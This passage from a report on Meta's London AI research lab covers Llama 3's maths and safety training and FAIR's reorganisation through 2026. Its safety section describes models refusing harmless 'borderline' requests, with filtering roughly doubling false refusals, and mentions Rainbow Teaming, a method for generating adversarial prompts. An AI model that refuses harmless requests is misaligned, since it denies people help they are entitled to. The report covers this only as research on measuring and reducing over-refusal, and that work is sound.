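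These methods resemble Llama 3's. Raileanu and Sharath Raparthy co-wrote both studies and were core contributors to Llama 3, and Taylor told Lambert that Havrilla had been working along similar lines to Taylor's team. But the mathematics section of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* cites neither study, and shared sources could explain much of the resemblance. Meta and Havrilla's team both drew, for instance, on earlier work by Welleck and colleagues on training models to correct their mistakes. Without evidence of influence, the studies are best treated as parallel work.

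### The results, and what came next

In July 2024, Llama 3's maths scores were close to those of the best closed models. MATH is a harder set of competition problems. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.5 | 95.1 | 96.8 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| MATH | 51.9 | 68.0 | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |

These scores reflect pre-training as well as the reasoning team's work. About a quarter of the pre-training tokens concerned mathematics and reasoning. Meta found that the pre-training data overlapped with 41% of GSM8K, but estimated that this raised the largest model's score by only 1.3 points. Both benchmarks are far too easy for the leading models of late 2026.

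Llama 3's training used correct answers mainly to choose examples for fine-tuning. Soon afterwards, from 2025, developers put much more computing power into reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In this method, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made the approach widely known in January 2025 with its model R1, which learned to write long chains of thought, check its work and backtrack when it found a mistake. DeepSeek also reported little success with stepwise reward models and tree search, two methods used for Llama 3.

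This development supports Taylor's view that training should aim at outcomes. It also fits the finding by Havrilla and colleagues that simply checking the final answer works about as well as more elaborate rewards. Their finding about exploration is harder to apply to later work, since developers have trained much larger models for much longer. Researchers in the newer field still cite the study, for example in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025).

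### Safety and the cost of refusing

Safety training has no set of correct answers to check responses against. Meta instead tracked two measures. The violation rate is how often a model's response breaks a safety policy, and the false refusal rate is how often the model refuses a harmless request. Lowering one tends to raise the other. Either is easy to bring to zero alone, the violation rate by refusing every request and the false refusal rate by answering every request.

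The hard cases are what Meta calls borderline prompts, harmless requests that look like harmful ones. One example is a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. The Llama 2 team had tested its model on such prompts. For Llama 3, Meta also added them to the training data and built internal tests with more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability.

Most of the safety data came from human annotators, whom Meta hired through outside vendors. Meta found that the quality of this data mattered more than the amount. It also found that annotators made mistakes, especially on subtle policies, so it built AI tools to help check their work. Meta supplemented the human data with synthetic examples, some of which it generated using Rainbow Teaming, a method co-developed in London. Raileanu's CV lists twelve authors for the Rainbow Teaming paper. Six of them, including Raileanu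 and Raparthy, are on the Llama 3 contributor lists, and Meta thanks a seventh, Eric Hambro. Rainbow Teaming connects London to Llama 3's safety training, but it was a small part of the safety work, and no source found so far names a London lead for safety.

During supervised fine-tuning, Meta mixed safety examples with ordinary helpful ones. The safety examples showed either a safe response to an adversarial prompt, which is written to draw out a harmful answer, or a helpful response to a borderline prompt. A model trained only on the first kind may learn to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. In the more challenging risk areas, Meta used a higher share of borderline examples.

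Meta then used DPO to reinforce the distinction with pairs of better and worse answers to both kinds of prompt. For a borderline prompt, the better answer might be helpful and the worse one a refusal. Meta found that pairs worked particularly well when the two answers were nearly orthogonal in an embedding space. An embedding represents a text as a long list of numbers, and similar texts have similar lists. Nearly orthogonal answers therefore have little in common, which presumably makes it clearer what the model should learn.

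The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data in its training mixture than the 70-billion-parameter model to become comparably safe. Meta attributed this to larger models being better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. A small model that confuses the two can reduce its violations only by refusing more of both, which is probably why Meta also found it harder to balance violation and false refusal rates in smaller models.

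In Meta's tests, the largest Llama 3 model violated safety policies much less often than a competing open model, but refused more harmless requests. Developers could lower the violation rate further with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens prompts and answers. Screening both cut violations in English by 86% but roughly doubled false refusals, while in French it cut violations by 59% and raised false refusals by 29%. Meta did not name the competitors or release the tests, and acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce the results.

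## From research lab to product group, and the dispute over FAIR's mission

FAIR's research reached Llama mostly through people who changed teams. Citations are weaker evidence of influence, since the Llama 3 report cites Toolformer and a paper by Mekala and colleagues without adopting the main method of either. Of the London work covered so far, only Rainbow Teaming is a method that Meta clearly adopted.

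People also moved from products into research. Taylor and Stojnic came to Meta with a website to run, and Taylor told Lambert that they were "product people who ended up doing hardcore research". They switched because they expected computing power to become the scarce resource in AI and wanted to be building large systems when it did. Galactica was a research project, but Taylor said the team had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, to supply a writing assistant that could fill in citations. Most of that team went on to train Llama, which was in a sense a return to product work.

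### Raileanu's move to GenAI

Raileanu moved in the more usual direction, from FAIR to GenAI. Her February 2023 CV places her at FAIR in London and lists her interests as deep reinforcement learning, generalisation and self-supervised learning. By 2025, her CV placed her on GenAI's "Llama Research Agents Team", and the first interests it listed were AI scientists, agents and tool use. Both versions date her job at Meta from October 2021, so neither shows when she moved.

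On her homepage from her Meta years, Raileanu writes that she started and led the Llama 3 tool use team. She also credits the team's research on agents with enabling products that hundreds of millions of people used, including the Meta AI assistant and an agent for advertisers. The first claim is specific and fits her listing as a core contributor, but the second is harder to assess because many other teams built those products.

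The third route is through her interns. The 2025 CV dates Havrilla's and Mekala's internships to 2022, but the February 2023 CV mentions neither of them, though it lists 11 other people she mentored at FAIR in 2022. Their papers came out in early 2024, so the internships more likely took place in 2023, after Meta had set up GenAI.

The two lists also differ in subject. Of the 11 projects on the earlier one, only Kirk's mentions language models, and most of the rest are about reinforcement learning. The later CV adds six more FAIR interns under 2022, and five of their projects are about language models, on topics such as reasoning, tools and hallucination. This suggests that some of FAIR's London research had turned towards language models before Meta brought FAIR and GenAI closer together in 2024, although this is only one mentor's list, and people rewrite CVs to suit their current job.

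At least one FAIR trainee, Sharath Raparthy, became a core contributor to Llama 3. He was an AI resident at the lab in 2022, working on how agents learn new behaviours from a few examples, and then co-wrote both of Havrilla's reasoning studies.

### Open research inside the product group

Raileanu kept publishing after she joined GenAI, including *MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI agents that do machine learning research. Its first author, Deepak Nathani, was her intern at Meta in 2024. Several of its 17 authors, including Lovish Madaan, Dieuwke Hupkes and Nikolay Bashlykov, were core contributors to Llama 3.

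An agent in MLGym receives a research task and a working but mediocre solution, then edits code and runs experiments to improve it. The 13 tasks come from fields such as computer vision, language processing and game theory. The leading models of early 2025 could usually beat the starting solution, mostly by finding better training settings, but they did not invent new methods. The team released its code with the paper.

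A product organisation was still doing open research in early 2025, which is evidence that moving to GenAI did not mean working in secret. It is weaker evidence that researchers were free to choose their topics, because agents that speed up AI research are useful to a company trying to build better models.

### How Llama moved away from FAIR

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded FAIR in December 2013. Its stated mission was to advance AI "through open research for the benefit of all", according to *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025). London was one of its first three sites. By 2022 Meta had placed the lab under Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality division, and many researchers left.

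FAIR recovered its standing with the first Llama in February 2023, the same month Zuckerberg created GenAI. Accounts differ on which of the two groups built Llama 2. Goldman credits FAIR, then under Joelle Pineau, while the Llama 2 paper lists only GenAI. Both are probably partly right, and researchers likely carried on with the same work while the organisation around them changed.

More than half of the first Llama paper's 14 authors had left Meta within six months of its publication. Goldman, citing The Information, writes that many of the original Llama researchers left because of a fight over computing power with another research team, which was building a rival model that Meta later dropped. The first reported dispute over Llama's computing power was therefore between two research teams, not between researchers and a product group.

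In January 2024 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would bring FAIR and GenAI closer together, which a former FAIR leader called a "blow". Goldman describes the change as a consolidation into a single group, which is probably too strong, since Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (May 2025) still described FAIR as separate from the product structure. But the lab was not independent of that structure, since Pineau reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by TipRanks. Meanwhile, GenAI took over the development of Llama.

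Pineau announced on April 1, 2025 that she was leaving, writing to colleagues that it was "time to create space for others to pursue the work". Days later GenAI released Llama 4. Researchers criticised the release as rushed and opaque, and suspected Meta of inflating the model's scores. Rob Fergus, who had been Raileanu's doctoral adviser in New York, came from Google DeepMind to run FAIR.

In late May, Cox split Meta's AI work between a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, which took charge of Llama. In June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Wang became head of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun stayed on as FAIR's chief scientist but would report to Wang, a source told Fortune (2025).

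By the end of August, about three months after Cox created AGI Foundations, Wang had dissolved it and divided the new organisation into four teams. A small group called TBD Lab would train the large models. FAIR would develop ideas for those models, as The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang* describes. The other two teams would handle product research and infrastructure.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, while TBD Lab kept hiring. Wang promised in a memo, quoted in *Meta is reportedly downsizing its legacy AI research team*, that "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". LeCun left at the end of the year. He co-founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Claw Times.

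FAIR still existed in mid-2026. That June, Meta hired the founders of the security startup Virtue AI. According to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026), two of them, Sanmi Koyejo and Dawn Song, were to report to different executives, Koyejo to Fergus, the head of FAIR, and Song to Nat Friedman. Days later, Hale (2026) called Song Meta's vice president of AI research in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*. Fergus apparently no longer had sole charge of research at Meta, though it is unclear how his job related to Song's.

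### What was FAIR for?

Meta's leaders argued that research and product development should be closely linked. In written comments to Goldman in April 2025, the company said that cooperation between FAIR and GenAI improved coordination and sped up decisions, and that FAIR's long-term work "will ultimately allow us to build our best products". Meta was justifying long-term research by its benefit to products, which the lab's original mission statement had not done.

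The promised benefits of coordination are hard to find in Llama 4. It came out 15 months after Meta brought the two organisations closer together, and by many accounts it left the company further behind its rivals. But one bad release can have many causes, and a more independent FAIR might not have done any better.

LeCun, by contrast, told Goldman that FAIR was at "a new beginning", because a separate product group left it free to work on what he called advanced machine intelligence, or AMI: machines that understand the world, reason and plan, and learn as efficiently as people and animals do. He doubted that large language models would ever reach human-level intelligence, so in his view FAIR had not lost much by giving up Llama. Pineau also said that Meta still strongly supported exploratory research and a distinct FAIR.

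Fortune (2025) noted in June that FAIR had never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence. Within months, however, Meta had made FAIR part of an organisation named after superintelligence and told it to supply ideas for larger models. LeCun then left and named his startup after the goal he had set for FAIR. This suggests that he thought he could pursue his own version of long-term work better elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that FAIR had abandoned such work.

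The harshest criticism came from former staff. Goldman spoke to seven former Meta employees, several of them from FAIR, and one said the lab had been "dying a slow death". They complained that FAIR had lost people, computing power and the freedom to explore. One researcher, who left in 2021, remembered being able to propose a project to a manager and simply start work on it. Another critic, who left in 2023, thought Zuckerberg "clearly values GenAI over FAIR". Their first-hand knowledge of FAIR's culture predates the 2024 reorganisation.

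Goldman counted at least eight top researchers who had left in the previous year, under 1% of a lab of around 1,000 people, though a head count understates the loss of people like the two Llama researchers who went on to found Mistral AI, a French competitor. The October 2025 cuts are stronger evidence for the complaints, since Meta was shrinking FAIR while it hired for TBD Lab. However, the reports do not break down the 600 jobs by team, so FAIR's share is unknown.

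The evidence on how Meta divided computing power is poor. Former employees said FAIR got less than the generative AI teams, and Meta replied that it does not comment on how it allocates computing. Later in 2025, according to R&D World, people familiar with the matter told CNBC that FAIR and the product teams had been competing for computing power, but this does not show which got more. Even if FAIR did get less, that might have been reasonable, because training a model like Llama takes far more computing than most research projects.

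The complaint about FAIR's purpose has the best support. Wang's reorganisation gave FAIR the job of feeding its work into larger models. That differs from letting researchers pick their own subjects, and the difference is clear without seeing confidential budgets. Open publication is a separate matter, as MLGym shows, because a lab can publish everything it does and still have less say over what it works on.

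Some former staff thought the change was healthy. William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral research at FAIR, called the earlier years a "honeymoon period". Erik Meijer, whose team at Meta lost their jobs in 2022, went further and said it would be great if FAIR disappeared. He proposed that companies fund basic research at universities unconditionally and keep their own researchers close to the product teams. Raileanu's work on Llama 3 closely resembled the second half of that proposal, because she worked inside the product organisation. She also advised doctoral students at University College London (UCL).

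### Bottom-up research and top-down bets

Taylor's explanation has more to do with the kind of work language models require than with Meta's intentions. He told Lambert that FAIR had always been "a very bottom up organization", and that PyTorch, the widely used machine learning software, came about that way. He thought OpenAI had pulled ahead because its leaders saw the potential of language models early and concentrated the company on them. Building the models, he said, was in many ways "more of an engineering problem than it was a research problem".

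Taylor's own career both supports and complicates this. Galactica was a bottom-up project, and its team chose to work on language models before ChatGPT existed, when Taylor says they were not a priority for Meta. FAIR's culture did not prevent researchers from recognizing early that language models would matter, but it left seven or eight people competing with OpenAI, which Taylor estimated had perhaps 200. The 2023 dispute over computing power also fits his account, since two research teams were building rival language models and nobody decided early enough which one should get the machines.

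Meta's later models offer some further support. Wang's organisation is much more top-down, and within a year it had produced Muse Spark, which Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called the company's most credible AI model yet. Two more models followed in October 2026, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable to date. But Wang also had a large budget and many expensive new hires, so management style alone can't explain the improvement. It is also unclear how much FAIR contributed to the Muse models. If its ideas went into them, the August 2025 plan worked roughly as Wang intended.

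Taylor did not think the top-down approach would always be suitable. He said the field in 2024 was in "heavy exploitation mode" and hoped it would return to trying completely different things once the existing benchmarks ran out. One of the former FAIR researchers who spoke to Goldman made almost the same prediction, and said this was why companies keep labs like FAIR at all.

### What happened in London

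Almost none of this evidence is specific to London. Goldman does not say which offices the former employees worked in. The October 2025 cuts reportedly included at least 318 jobs at Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park, California, but no figure for London has been reported. The number of FAIR researchers still in London in late 2026 is not public.

Meta closed its Rathbone Square office, in central London, and moved the staff to buildings in King's Cross and on Brock Street. Raileanu's address was Rathbone Square in February 2023 and Canal Reach, in King's Cross, by 2025. The move is not evidence of a retreat from research. Meta said the closure would not reduce its UK workforce, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Meta shutters London office*.

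Meta separately cut jobs in Britain, probably in 2023. ChainCatcher's *Meta plans to cut more than 10% of its UK workforce*, citing the Financial Times, gives a total of at least 687 positions, mostly in London. Nearly 60 were in Reality Labs and the AI team, compared with 250 at Instagram. Some of the 60 may have been FAIR researchers, but the figure doesn't separate them from people who worked on headsets.

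Taylor had left Meta by the time he spoke to Lambert in 2024, but his current work is close to what he did there. He co-founded and now runs General Reasoning, a London company building models for long stretches of work and decision-making, according to AI Engineer's *Ross Taylor*.

Raileanu left for Google DeepMind in May 2025, according to her 2026 CV. Meta Superintelligence Labs did not yet exist and the job cuts were five months away, so neither can explain her decision. She has not publicly tied it to the dispute over FAIR. Since October 2025 she has led DeepMind's Open-Endedness team, which studies systems that keep generating new problems and learning from them. Two of the doctoral students she mentored at FAIR in 2022, Minqi Jiang and Mikayel Samvelyan, were already working on open-ended learning.
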